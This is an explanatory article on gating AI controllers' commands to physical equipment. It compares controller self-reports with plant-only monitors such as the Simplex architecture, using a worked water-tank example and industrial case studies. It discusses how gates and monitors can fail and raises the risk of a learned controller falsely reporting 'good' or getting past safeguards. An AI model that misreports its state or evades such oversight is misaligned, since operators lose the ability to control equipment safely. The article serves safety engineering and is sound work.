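# Runtime self-reporting by AI controllers and the gating of their commands to physical equipment

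## AI controllers, status reports and command gates

An AI controller is a learned model, or a software agent built on one, that controls physical equipment, for example by setting how far a valve opens, how fast a pump turns or whether a breaker closes. Some AI controllers also issue a self-report while they run, which is a machine-readable statement of their own operating state. A gate is a separate component that receives every command before the equipment does and can pass, change, weaken or stop it. Engineers disagree about how much the self-report should influence the gate's decision.

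Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, as distinct from information technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do. This includes a building's heating and fire controls as well as a refinery's.

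### The control loop

A water tank supplies a small town and overflows if the water rises above 10 m. A sensor measures the level. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the level the operators want (8 m), and works out how much water to let in. It sends a command to an actuator, here a motorised valve on the inlet pipe. The valve moves, the level changes, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop starts again. The physical process under control (the tank, its water and its pipes) is called the plant.

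*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the same arrangement in general form, with commands going out through an actuator and information coming back through a sensor. The return path is a weak point because feedback can be wrong, missing or manipulated, and a controller with a bad reading will issue commands that don't fit the plant's actual state.

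Some numbers make the tank easier to follow. Its floor covers 50 square metres, so each metre of depth holds 50 cubic metres of water. The town normally draws 5 cubic metres a minute and the valve can let in anything from 0 to 15. The level therefore changes, in metres per minute, by

(inflow − outflow) / 50.

With the valve fully open, the water climbs 20 cm a minute and gets from 8 m to the limit in ten minutes.

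A simple formula can control this tank by setting the inflow, in cubic metres a minute, to 5 plus the difference between 8 and the level in metres (5 + (8 − level)). At 8 m the inflow is 5, which matches the town's water use. At 9 m it is 4, so the level falls back towards 8 m. This rule will be the fallback controller, the simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the AI controller's command is not used. An AI controller could do better by learning the town's pattern of water use and filling the tank before the morning rush, whereas the simple rule increases the inflow only after the level drops.

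### Where the AI sits

The Purdue model, a common map of industrial networks, sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses the model to show where AI fits among these levels. The third column of the table below adds the tank.

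| Purdue level | What belongs there | In the tank example | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, inlet valve | Source of training data |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | The small computer that moves the valve | Light pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
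| 2, local supervision | Operators' screens and the systems behind them | The control-room display for this tank | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Production management, long-term data records | Records and schedules for the whole waterworks | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Ordinary office IT | Billing and planning | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of exported data |

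Most of these uses end in advice or an alarm, and a person then decides what to do. For example, Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes Emerson's Ovation agents for power and water companies as helping operators resolve problems faster. An operator still has a chance to ignore bad advice.

Other AI systems control equipment directly. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, put several AI agents in control of acid gas removal, the step that strips corrosive gases from raw natural gas. The company trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions stayed in force. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less amine (the absorbing chemical) and steam and about 5% less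 power, and needed far fewer manual interventions. The same algorithm also runs at an ENEOS chemical plant in Japan. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of the company's CENTUM control system that supports AI control, on sale from 19 November 2026.

Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as AI that can handle new situations "to a certain extent". A command gate is meant for the situations the AI cannot handle.

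An AI with direct control may set the valve position itself, choose a setpoint for a conventional controller to reach, or, as *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes, adapt the conventional controller's parameters. In most current designs, the AI works within limits that the underlying control system sets, so many sites already have a gate of some kind, even if nobody there calls it that.

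*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes the design of PACMAN, the software that hosts machine-learning controllers for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, a machine that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field. PACMAN gathers and checks sensor data, runs a model, and passes the model's output to a controller that calculates commands. It then prepares those commands for the actuators but never sends them directly to the hardware. They go first to a middle layer of software, which may accept or reject a request for total beam power according to configured limits. A bottom layer then converts the remaining commands into voltages.

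### Constrained, unstable, unreliable

A self-report can cover many things, but three states matter most to a gate.

A controller is constrained when it is at a limit or cannot meet all its requirements, so that its command differs from the one it would otherwise issue. Suppose the fire brigade opens the hydrants and the town's draw from the tank jumps to 20 cubic metres a minute. The AI controller opens the inlet valve fully, but this supplies only 15 cubic metres a minute, and the tank's level still drops 10 cm a minute. The controller is constrained, but its command is correct. If a gate cut the inflow because the controller reported "constrained", the tank would empty sooner.

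A controller is unstable when its commands, or the plant's response to them, oscillate or grow instead of settling. For example, suppose a long pipe connects a valve to a tank, so that water arrives five minutes after the valve moves. The controller opens the valve, the level does not change, and the controller opens it further. Then all the water arrives at once, and the controller closes the valve too far. Inflow goes from 3 to 9, then to 1, then to 13. Every sensor is working and each command looks plausible by itself. Because the fault is in the sequence, checking commands one at a time can miss it.

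A controller is unreliable when information available to it gives reason to expect that its output will be wrong, for example because its inputs are faulty or unlike its training data. PACMAN checks its inputs for such problems by testing whether the calculation of the plasma's shape has converged, whether temperature readings are above zero, and whether the latest measurement is too old. If an essential measurement is missing, the model does not run in that cycle and computes no command.

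A command can also be unreliable when the model's confidence is high. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 7 m. The model has data from thousands of nights at 7 m, so it confidently commands an inflow of 10 cubic metres a minute, and half an hour later the tank overflows. The reading stayed at 7 m even though more water was coming in than going out, which was a reason to doubt it, but the model's confidence score did not take this into account. A separate check on the inputs would have caught the problem, but without one the controller has nothing to report.

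Barak Or, founder of the company STATE16, calls this kind of event a silent failure. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) defines it as a case where the gate authorises a command that is wrong for the true state of the world, or that the evidence was too thin to justify. Under the second condition, a command that rests on a dead sensor counts as a failure even if it turns out well.

### What a gate can do with a command

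In Or's formal version, a gate takes in the proposed action, the estimated state of the world, the constraints in force and whatever runtime evidence is available, and returns one of five decisions: authorise, modify, block, fall back or escalate. Down-weighting, which Or's set leaves out, makes six. In the terms used from here on, a gate can

- pass the command unchanged;
- modify it, usually to the nearest command that respects the limits;
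- down-weight it, by mixing it with the fallback controller's command so that the AI gets a smaller share;
- withhold it, so that it never reaches the equipment;
- hand control to the fallback controller;
- refer the command to a person.

For example, shortly before seven in the morning, the tank's level is 9 m, the valve is letting in 8 cubic metres a minute and the town is drawing 5. The AI controller forecasts that the morning rush will raise the draw to 14, so it commands an inflow of 12. But the flow meter on the outlet pipe stopped sending data a few minutes ago, so the forecast is based on old readings. The controller sends the command with a self-report that reads "unreliable, outlet meter missing".

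The gate receives both. If the rush does not come and the town keeps drawing 5, the outcome depends on which of the six actions the gate takes.

| Gate action | Inflow (cubic metres a minute) | Change in level | Time until the tank reaches 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 12 | +14 cm a minute | 7 minutes |
| Modify: cap the inflow so that at least ten minutes remain | 10 | +10 cm a minute | 10 minutes |
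| Withhold: the valve stays where it is | 8 | +6 cm a minute | 17 minutes |
| Refer to a person: the valve stays where it is meanwhile | 8 | +6 cm a minute | 17 minutes |
| Down-weight: one quarter AI, three quarters fallback | 6 | +2 cm a minute | 50 minutes |
| Hand to the fallback controller | 4 | −2 cm a minute | Never, at this draw |

These times assume a fixed inflow, but in practice the controller sends a new command every cycle and the gate evaluates it. Withholding the command, though it sounds more cautious, fills the tank almost three times as fast as down-weighting it, because withholding leaves the valve where it was when the command arrived, which was already too far open.

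If the rush does come, the AI controller does better than the fallback. With the town drawing 14, the AI controller's command would have lowered the level by a harmless 4 cm a minute. The fallback controller would start by losing 20 cm a minute, and because it opens the valve only as the level drops, it would empty the tank in a little under two hours if demand stayed that high. It has earned its trust under ordinary conditions, which are different from this morning's.

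### Why withholding is not always safe

When a gate withholds a command to a valve, the valve still has some position, and the plant keeps responding to that position. Physical equipment therefore has no neutral state like the one in office work, where blocking an action usually leaves things as they were.

In the tank example, the level is now 9.6 m and the valve is letting in 10. The AI controller still reports itself unreliable, but it correctly commands a cut to 4. If the gate withholds that command, the valve stays where it is and the tank overflows in four minutes. Engineers could build the valve to close whenever commands stop arriving, but then the tank would lose 10 cm a minute at normal draw, and the town would run out of water in about an hour and a half. Both defaults are safe only for a limited time.

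The time available to act varies enormously between plants. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m a second covers 0.3 m before its brakes respond and another 0.45 m while braking. A safety margin of 0.2 m brings the required clearance to 0.95 m. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m that the sensors can confirm is clear, the gate should not let the robot carry on, however sensible the planned route looks. Discarding the command is not enough if the wheels keep turning at the last speed they were given, so the gate must quickly send a stop command. After another quarter of a second, the robot has travelled 0.3 m and needs 0.75 m to halt, but only 0.5 m remains. On DIII-D, some plasma instabilities develop within milliseconds, and PACMAN aims to complete a cycle every 5 to 50 milliseconds, which is too fast to refer commands to a person. CISA and its partners urge caution with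 AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

So a gate always chooses between one course of action and another. Engineers propose four ways to decide whether a command should be carried out.

- The controller's own report should decide, because the controller has information about its limits, inputs and training that no outside check has; Google built part of this idea into its data-centre cooling system.
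- A plant monitor should decide, using only the measured state of the plant and the proposed command, because a tank overflows at 10 m whatever the controller reports.
- The report and the plant monitor should decide together, because each can catch failures that the other misses.
- People or conventional automation should have the last word, because operators already understand and test those safeguards, and a learned controller should not be able to talk its way past them.

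## The case for acting on the controller's own report

An AI controller can have evidence of a problem several minutes before the plant shows any sign of it. On the morning when the tank's outlet meter fails, the level is 9 m, well within its limits. The tank is taking in 12 cubic metres a minute and releasing 5, so a plant monitor set to raise an alarm at 9.5 m would do so after about three and a half minutes, halfway to an overflow. The AI controller has evidence as soon as the meter's data stops, because its forecast depends on that meter. A plant monitor might also detect the failed meter, but it cannot determine whether this command relied on it.

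Sensors cannot detect some of the evidence that a controller's command may be unreliable. An optimiser may find no command that meets all its requirements, or ten copies of a forecasting model may produce ten different forecasts, without any change in the water in the tank. The argument for self-reports is that a gate should get this information while there is still time to use it. Process plants have used a simpler version of this idea for decades.

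### Status codes that travel with a signal

Foundation Fieldbus is a digital network that links instruments and valves in process plants. Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine (2022) illustrates it with a tank much like the town's. One block of software reads the level from a pressure transmitter, a second works out the inflow, and a third moves the inlet valve. Every message between blocks contains a status as well as a value.

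The status gives a quality (good, uncertain or bad), a more specific substatus, and any limit that applies. Profibus, a competing network, packs these into one byte. KROHNE, a maker of flow meters, documents a layout with two bits for the quality, four for the substatus and two for the limit. In that layout, 10 0000 10 means good quality, nothing unusual, and a value at its upper limit. Reglab's *Соответствие состояния данных переменных*, from a controller maker's manual, defines "high limited" as a value from a block that cannot generate or use a higher one.

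A gate depends on how the next block reacts to the status it receives. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a product manual, describes this reaction for the block that moves a valve. If the controller's setpoint arrives with the status "bad" and the fault persists for a configured time, the block either holds the valve where it is or moves it to a preset position. The controller can also trigger this response by sending the substatus "initiate fault state". OPC Foundation's *Process Value Qualifier and StatusCode Relationship for RIOforPA*, part of an industrial data standard, lists that substatus under good quality, so a controller can send a valid number and still direct the valve to its safe position. A control block that receives a bad measurement reverts to manual, and an operator can then set its output.

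Blocks also send status upstream, to prevent a fault called windup. Many controllers include a term that keeps growing for as long as an error lasts, so that even a small persistent error is eventually corrected. Suppose engineers add such a term to the tank's fallback rule, raising its command by 0.5 cubic metres a minute for every minute that the level is one metre too low. A fire then raises the town's draw to 15, the most the valve can supply, and the level stays at 7 m. After twenty minutes, the command has grown from 15 to 25, although the valve was already fully open. When the fire is out and the draw returns to 5, the tank fills at 20 cm a minute, and the command is still above 18 when the water reaches 10 m and spills over. If the valve block had reported "high limited", the controller would have stopped raising its command at 15. It would have begun to close the valve before the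 level was back at 8 m, and the level would have peaked at about 9.7 m.

A controller can receive a similar message when its command is not in use. *How far is a PID block allowed to wind up when HighLimited*, a thread on an Emerson user forum, describes a flow controller and a pressure controller that share one valve through a selector, which passes on the lower command. The selector sends the status "not selected, high limited" to the controller with the higher command, and that controller switches off its integral term, which would otherwise keep growing.

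Rosemount's manual also covers what happens when reports stop. An outside computer may supply a block's setpoint, which is roughly where an AI controller would connect. That computer must keep writing the setpoint with the status "good cascade" within a set time. If it fails to, the block stops taking setpoints from it and returns to local automatic control, even if the computer has not reported a fault.

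NE 107 is a recommendation on device health from NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries. According to NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised*, it covers only sensors and actuators. The 2017 edition ranks the status signals by priority and recommends that devices indicate any change immediately. OPC Foundation's *DeviceHealth property* defines the states. A device may have failed, be undergoing a functional check, need maintenance, or be "off-spec", which means that it is operating outside its specified range or that its diagnostics suggest its values have drifted. In the condensed version of the OPC status codes, failure becomes "bad", off-spec becomes "uncertain", and a device that only needs maintenance counts as "good". Off-spec is the closest of these states to distribution shift, but a sensor comes with a stated range and a learned controller usually doesn't.

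In electrical substations, the IEC 61850 standard gives each value a validity (good, questionable or invalid) and a set of flags for the reason. The flags defined by the IEC (2020), the international standards body for electrical technology, include ones for values that are out of range, out of calibration or too old. An on–off signal that switches in the same direction twice within a set time is flagged "oscillatory". Its validity drops to questionable, then to invalid if it is still switching after a configured number of changes. According to LF Energy's *Quality information*, equipment that stops sending data triggers the "old data" flag. The health of the equipment is recorded separately. For example, Schneider Electric's *Logical Node* lists a mandatory attribute for the physical health of a circuit breaker's control device.

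The receiver decides how to handle a doubtful value and can be stricter than the sender. WinCC OA, a supervisory control program, treats "questionable" as invalid. In Siemens' *SIPROTEC 5, High-Voltage Bay Controller, Manual* (2017), the receiving device marks a value invalid if any of the detailed flags is set, and engineers can configure a substitute value for the device to use instead. A gate for AI commands could likewise decide how to handle a doubtful report and be stricter than the controller that sent it.

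These codes are a good precedent for having a controller report its own faults, but a weaker one for the content of an AI controller's reports. Most of them describe faults with a definite test, such as a broken wire or a value that hasn't changed in ten seconds, but an AI controller can also fail when all its wiring is sound.

| Controller state | Nearest existing code | What the code leaves out |
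|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Fieldbus "low limited" and "high limited" | Requirements that no command can satisfy together |
| Unstable | IEC 61850 "oscillatory" | Swings in a continuous command, since the flag applies only to on–off signals |
| Unreliable | Fieldbus "bad" and "uncertain", NE 107 "off-spec", IEC 61850 "old data" | Healthy inputs in a combination that the model has never met |

### Limits and infeasible problems

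"Constrained" is the easiest state to compute, because the controller only has to compare the command it calculated with the command it can send and set a flag if they differ. Ordinary controllers already do this. The control block in Schneider Electric's *Output Pin Description* has separate outputs for "minimum limit active", "maximum limit active" and "anti-windup active". Endress+Hauser's *FOUNDATION Fieldbus temperature transmitter* describes a block that passes the limit flag to the blocks after it. The block clears the flag only once the output has moved back from the limit by a configured margin. Without that margin, a command hovering around the limit would switch the flag on and off every cycle.

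A controller that optimises can also report which constraints limit its command, and how strongly. It searches for the command u that minimises an objective J(u), subject to constraints written as g(u) ≤ 0. A constraint is active if the best command lies at its limit, where g(u) = 0. Most solvers also return a multiplier for each active constraint, which estimates how far the objective would fall if the limit were relaxed by one unit. A larger multiplier indicates that the limit has more effect on the command.

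Active constraints are often a sign of good control, because a plant tends to be cheapest to run at the limits its rules allow.

It is more serious if the solver finds no answer. Suppose the tank must stay above 6 m, repairs to the supply main limit the inflow to 10, and the hydrants are drawing 20 while the level is 6.1 m. The water drops at least 20 cm a minute whatever the controller does, so it falls below 6 m within half a minute. The solver returns "infeasible", perhaps with the command that breaks the 6 m rule by the least. Without the report, a gate would receive only a command to open the valve to 10, which looks routine.

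### Oscillation and growing error

A controller can detect instability by dividing the size of each swing in its commands by the size of the one before. The oscillation is growing if this ratio stays above 1 and dying out if it stays below 1. In the example with the long inlet pipe, the swings in inflow were 6, 8 and 12, which gives ratios of 1.33 and 1.5. A gate that stores past commands could calculate the same ratios, but the controller also has the reason for each change, so it can leave out a swing that it made because an operator moved the setpoint.

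A more general test uses a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a formula V(x) that works like a measure of energy. It is zero when the plant is at its target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, or

V(x at the next step) − V(x now) < 0,

the plant is settling, as a ball rolling in a bowl settles at the bottom when friction takes away its energy. If V stops falling while the plant is still away from its target, something is wrong.

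For the tank, the simplest choice is V = (level − 8)². At 9 m, V is 1. The fallback controller's inflow of 4 lowers the level to 8.98 m after a minute and V to 0.96, so it passes the test. The AI controller's inflow of 12 raises the level to 9.14 m if the draw stays at 5, and V rises to 1.30, so it fails. But the AI controller would also fail when working correctly, because its purpose is to fill the tank above 8 m before the morning rush.

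The remedy is to measure V from the level the controller planned. With a forecast draw of 14, an inflow of 12 should bring the level down to 8.96 m after one minute. The actual level is 9.14 m, a gap of 18 cm. After two minutes the gap is 36 cm and V has quadrupled. So while the level is still below 9.3 m, the controller has a clear sign that its forecast has failed. A plant monitor has the same level readings but not the plan, and 9.3 m is an acceptable level. The test can't distinguish an unstable loop from a bad forecast, so the report should give the growing gap as its reason without diagnosing the cause.

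Someone has to choose what V measures. A single average temperature for the room could keep falling while one rack overheated. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a Lyapunov-based cooling method that assesses temperature rack by rack, whereas earlier methods assumed the same temperature throughout.

### Disagreeing models and unfamiliar inputs

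"Unreliable" is the hardest of the three states to compute, because the controller has to estimate its own error without the right answer to compare with. One method is to train several models and check whether their predictions agree. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of this method in BCOOLER, a system from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane that controls chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning. The team trained ten neural networks with the same structure but different starting weights, and gave each the data in a different order. The predictions of such networks tend to agree for situations that are common in the data and to differ where examples are rare.

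BCOOLER uses the networks' disagreement as a safety margin. For each possible action, it adds one standard deviation to the networks' average prediction for a sensor and discards the action if the sum exceeds the limit. For example, if the limit on the water temperature is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.4°F, BCOOLER keeps the action when the standard deviation is 0.3°F, because the sum is 44.7°F. When the standard deviation is 0.9°F, the sum is 45.3°F and BCOOLER discards the action, even though the average prediction is within the limit.

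Agreement among the networks doesn't guarantee accuracy. Early in the project, the model often ignored the actions. The conventional controller that had produced most of the data nearly always made the same choices, so the model could predict well from temperatures and load alone. Ten networks with this fault could agree closely and all be wrong about what an action would do. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

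Another method measures the distance between the current inputs and the training data. The controller divides each input by its normal variation, so that degrees and litres count equally, and then finds the nearest training examples. The result depends on which inputs are included. When the tank's level sensor stuck at 7 m, a distance based only on the current level would have been close to zero, because 7 m was an ordinary reading. If the inputs had included the past half hour of levels and flows, the distance would have been large, because the training data contained no similar mismatch between the two.

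An unfamiliar reading can even be more accurate. At one of BCOOLER's sites, a chiller's temperature sensor read 2°F too high compared with the sensor on the main supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to correct for this by setting the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, its readings would have been better, but the learned correction would have been wrong, and the water would have come out 2°F above the limit until the model adapted. A distance score would therefore have been right to flag the new readings.

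A distance of 3.2 means little by itself, and the conformal p-value turns it into something easier to interpret. Engineers set aside n past situations that the model did not train on and compute a score for each, with higher scores for stranger situations. The controller scores the new situation in the same way and calculates

p = (number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one + 1) / (n + 1).

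If one of 199 calibration scores is at least as large as the new score, p = 2/200 = 0.01. If none is, p = 1/200 = 0.005, the lowest value possible with 199 calibration scores.

The method guarantees that if a new situation comes from the same conditions as the calibration examples, a p-value of 0.01 or less will turn up at most one time in a hundred. This limits false alarms, but experiments are needed to measure how many real failures the score misses. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a threshold of 0.01 allows about three false alarms a day in normal conditions. They would probably come in clusters, since consecutive readings are much alike. A gate that shut the AI out at every low p-value would soon annoy the operators.

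### What a usable report contains

A single warning light would not give the gate enough information to choose among its six possible actions. A usable report needs at least the fields below, shown with example values that the tank's AI controller might send when its outlet meter fails.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| State | Constrained: no. Unstable: no. Unreliable: yes |
| Reason | No data from the outlet meter since 06:51 |
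| Severity | 2 of 3: the forecast is out of date, but the level reading is sound |
| Command identifier | 48213 |
| Timestamp | 06:54:10 |
| Expiry time | 06:55:10 |

The controller should report its state with three separate flags because it can be in more than one state at once. If the hydrants open while the meter has failed, the controller is both constrained and unreliable. The "constrained" flag should also give the direction of the constraint, as Fieldbus does. A valve that can't open further can still close, and the gate may need it to.

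The reason the controller reports lets the gate respond to the specific fault. A missing outlet meter makes the forecast unreliable but does not affect the fallback controller, which uses only the level. If the level sensor fails, both controllers lose their main input, so switching to the fallback does not help.

Each severity number needs a fixed meaning, or different suppliers will give the same problem different numbers. Engineers should define the numbers by how the problem affects the controller's command. On the tank's scale, 1 could mean that the command is still sound, 2 that it may be worse than the fallback controller's, and 3 that the controller can't produce a usable command.

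The command identifier ties the report to one command, which is necessary because networks can delay messages or deliver them out of order. A "good" report for command 48212 must not count for command 48213, which the controller may have calculated after the meter failed.

A timestamp is only as reliable as its clock, so IEC 61850 attaches quality information to the time itself, including whether the clock is synchronised and how accurate it is. The expiry time serves the same purpose as that standard's "allowed age" for data. It has to be short compared with how long the plant can run before something goes wrong. At an inflow of 12, the tank has seven minutes, so a report that is valid for one minute leaves six. A one-minute expiry would be far too long for a moving warehouse robot.

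The last part of the design is a rule that the gate must treat a report as bad if it is missing, has expired, or carries the wrong identifier. A crashed controller can't report that it has crashed, so a gate that treated a missing report as good would treat a crashed controller as a working one. Rosemount's time limit for outside computers applies the same rule.

Under this rule, a brief network fault can take control away from an AI controller that is working well. A short grace period, like the valve block's wait before it moves to its preset position, makes this less likely. A "bad" status also doesn't specify what the valve should do, and freezing it whenever a report fails to arrive could flood the tank. The rule offers no protection against a controller that reports on time but wrongly reports "good".

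### Google's data-centre cooling

The best-known system that acts on its own confidence cools Google's data centres. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built an AI system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied by hand. The operators learned from the system but found this too much work, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the successor, which controls the cooling directly.

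Every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system calculates its confidence that each of the billions of possible actions is a good one, and drops those with low confidence. From the rest, it selects the actions that should use the least energy within the safety constraints.

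The AI system then checks the selected actions against a list of safety constraints that the data-centre operators wrote, and sends them from the cloud to the data centre. The local control system there checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

Google lists eight safety mechanisms, including the confidence filter and the double check. The other six are continuous monitoring for constraint violations, automatic failover to a neutral state if a violation occurs, smooth transfers during failover, constant communication between the cloud and the site, conventional rules as a backup, and an override that lets operators leave AI control at any time.

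When Google launched direct control, the cooling plant used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than it had historically. Nine months later the improvement was around 30%. Google had given up some savings for reliability by keeping the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used. The system still surprised the operators, one of whom described how it learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

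The controller itself did all the filtering by confidence. The local control system acted as a gate, but Gamble and Gao describe it as checking instructions against constraints and do not mention it using a confidence figure. Google's experience therefore supports calculating confidence and acting on it early, but does not show whether a separate gate could make good use of the same figure. It is also unclear how much the filter contributed, because the account gives neither the share of actions it removed nor any results without it.

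A good reason to filter actions inside the controller is that it can reject its first choice and still have its second, and thousands more after that. A gate receives only one command, and if it rejects that command, it can use only the fallback controller or some compromise. This suggests a division of labour in which the controller discards individual actions that it rates as doubtful and sends a report when even the best remaining action is doubtful.

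### AI cooling control since 2018

Google's figures are self-reported and compare the cooling plant with its past performance. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's earlier claim, a 40% cut in cooling energy from its 2016 recommendation system, drew criticism for a lack of peer review and reproducibility.

Luo and colleagues made a stricter comparison by alternating BCOOLER and Trane's conventional controller daily at two sites for three months. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER saved 9% at one site and 13% at the other; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the lower figure for a university campus and the higher for a mixed-use commercial building. Both controllers sometimes broke the comfort and equipment limits,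 at comparable rates. The trial was too short to test BCOOLER with and without its confidence margin, so this result, like Google's, is for the whole system.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a controller in a working data centre. The controller, which learns from existing operating records, saved 14 to 21% of the cooling system's energy over 2,000 hours of experiments without violating any safety or operating constraint.

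Other recent work adds checks around the controller. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes using a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the data centre, to evaluate the controller's decisions in real time before they take effect. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, plans a "shadow mode" in which the AI receives live data and calculates commands, which the system logs without carrying out, so that operators can compare them with the existing controller's. Shadow mode would suit self-reports well because engineers could check, without risking equipment, whether the warnings came before the bad commands.

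Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a new trial from July 2026 in which the two companies predict the thermal state of servers and adjust the cooling to match. But according to the September 2026 survey of data-centre AI, evidence from deployment still has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

BCOOLER is also a useful test of self-reporting because one of its internal results reached systems outside the controller. In each cycle, it considered up to 100,000 possible actions and discarded those it predicted would break a limit. If none remained, it gave control back to Trane's conventional rules, which served as the fallback controller. That handover is a self-report of the "constrained" kind.

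In some cycles BCOOLER did find that it had no permitted action. The team investigated and found that some constraints conflicted with one another. The facility managers had never had to write down their requirements so precisely, and the final list had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. At other times the constraints ruled out actions that the conventional controller took and that BCOOLER would otherwise have chosen. The engineers worked with Trane to relax the constraints. BCOOLER accurately reported each time that it had no permitted action, but the fault was in the constraints, and the chillers could have carried on safely.

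## The case for judging only the plant and the command

A gate that checked only the readings from BCOOLER's chillers would not have triggered when the controller ran out of permitted actions. Many safety engineers would build every gate that way, partly to avoid false alarms but mainly because they think the safety argument for a plant should not rest on a component that nobody can verify.

Verifying a controller means showing that it meets its requirements in every situation it may face. Engineers can do this for a rule as short as the tank's fallback controller. For realistic systems with learned parts, complete verification is not yet feasible, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). A self-report doesn't avoid this problem. If the gate passes a command because the controller reported "good", the safety argument depends on the software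 that produced the report, and that software usually depends on the same network, inputs and training data as the command. On this view, the gate should therefore treat the AI controller as a black box and judge only the plant and the command.

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then a system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the incident to introduce runtime assurance, which means checking an unverified controller's commands as it runs and overriding the unsafe ones. The controller in this case was the pilot, who couldn't report being unconscious. Auto GCAS didn't need a report because it worked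 from the aircraft's predicted path and a map of the terrain.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for such a gate, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, developed it with two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gave an early account of it. *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, by the same three researchers, presents the architecture as a way to upgrade a running system with commercial components that will inevitably contain bugs.

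A Simplex system has an advanced controller, here the AI controller, that performs well but is unverified. Its baseline controller, here the fallback controller, is simple and verified. The decision module is the gate, and in each cycle it sends one of the two controllers' commands to the equipment.

The safety proof is short and does not depend on the quality of the AI controller, which could even issue random commands. A state of the plant is recoverable if the fallback controller could take over there and keep the plant within its limits from then on. Before passing a command, the gate calculates the state the plant would be in one cycle later. It passes the command if the plant would stay within its limits during the cycle and end in a recoverable state. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over at once, while the plant is still recoverable. A plant that starts in a recoverable state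 therefore always stays in one.

The proof depends on the gate correctly identifying recoverable states and on the fallback controller doing what its designers claim. Only the gate and the fallback controller need verification, and both can be small.

A gate that judges only the plant and the command is convenient for anyone who expects to retrain the AI. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the gate gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the work when they change that controller. A gate that relied on self-reports would need a fresh check after each retraining, since new weights can change what a given confidence score means. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

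A second copy of the AI would make a poor fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component tend to share its faults, which is why Simplex pairs it with something built differently. *GURU* (2026) reports a similar worry among nuclear engineers about ordinary software, where their main concern about backup systems failing together is a fault present in every identical copy. It adds that the US nuclear regulator, in a review, expects physics-based models rather than learned ones in roles that matter for safety.

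### Where the gate must take over

The tank examples so far have let the inlet valve move instantly, but a large motorised valve may need a minute to close. Take a narrower tank than the town's, with the same valve and a floor of 12.5 square metres. With the valve fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises 1.2 m a minute, or 0.02 m a second. The gate makes a decision every 10 seconds, and the valve takes 60 seconds to close. If the gate lets the AI controller carry on for one more cycle, the water can keep rising for 70 seconds before the valve is shut. To keep the level below 10 m, the gate must take over at

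10 − 0.02 × (10 + 60) = 8.6 m.

Nothing looks wrong at 8.6 m. The result depends heavily on the plant and on how much the engineers are willing to assume about it.

| Tank and assumption | Possible further rise | Gate takes over at |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tank, full flow until the valve is shut | 1.40 m | 8.60 m |
| Narrow tank, flow falls steadily as the valve closes | 0.80 m | 9.20 m |
| Town's tank, full flow until the valve is shut | 0.35 m | 9.65 m |
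| Town's tank with the five-minute inlet pipe, same assumption | 1.85 m | 8.15 m |

In the last row, water already in the pipe keeps arriving for five minutes after the valve has shut.

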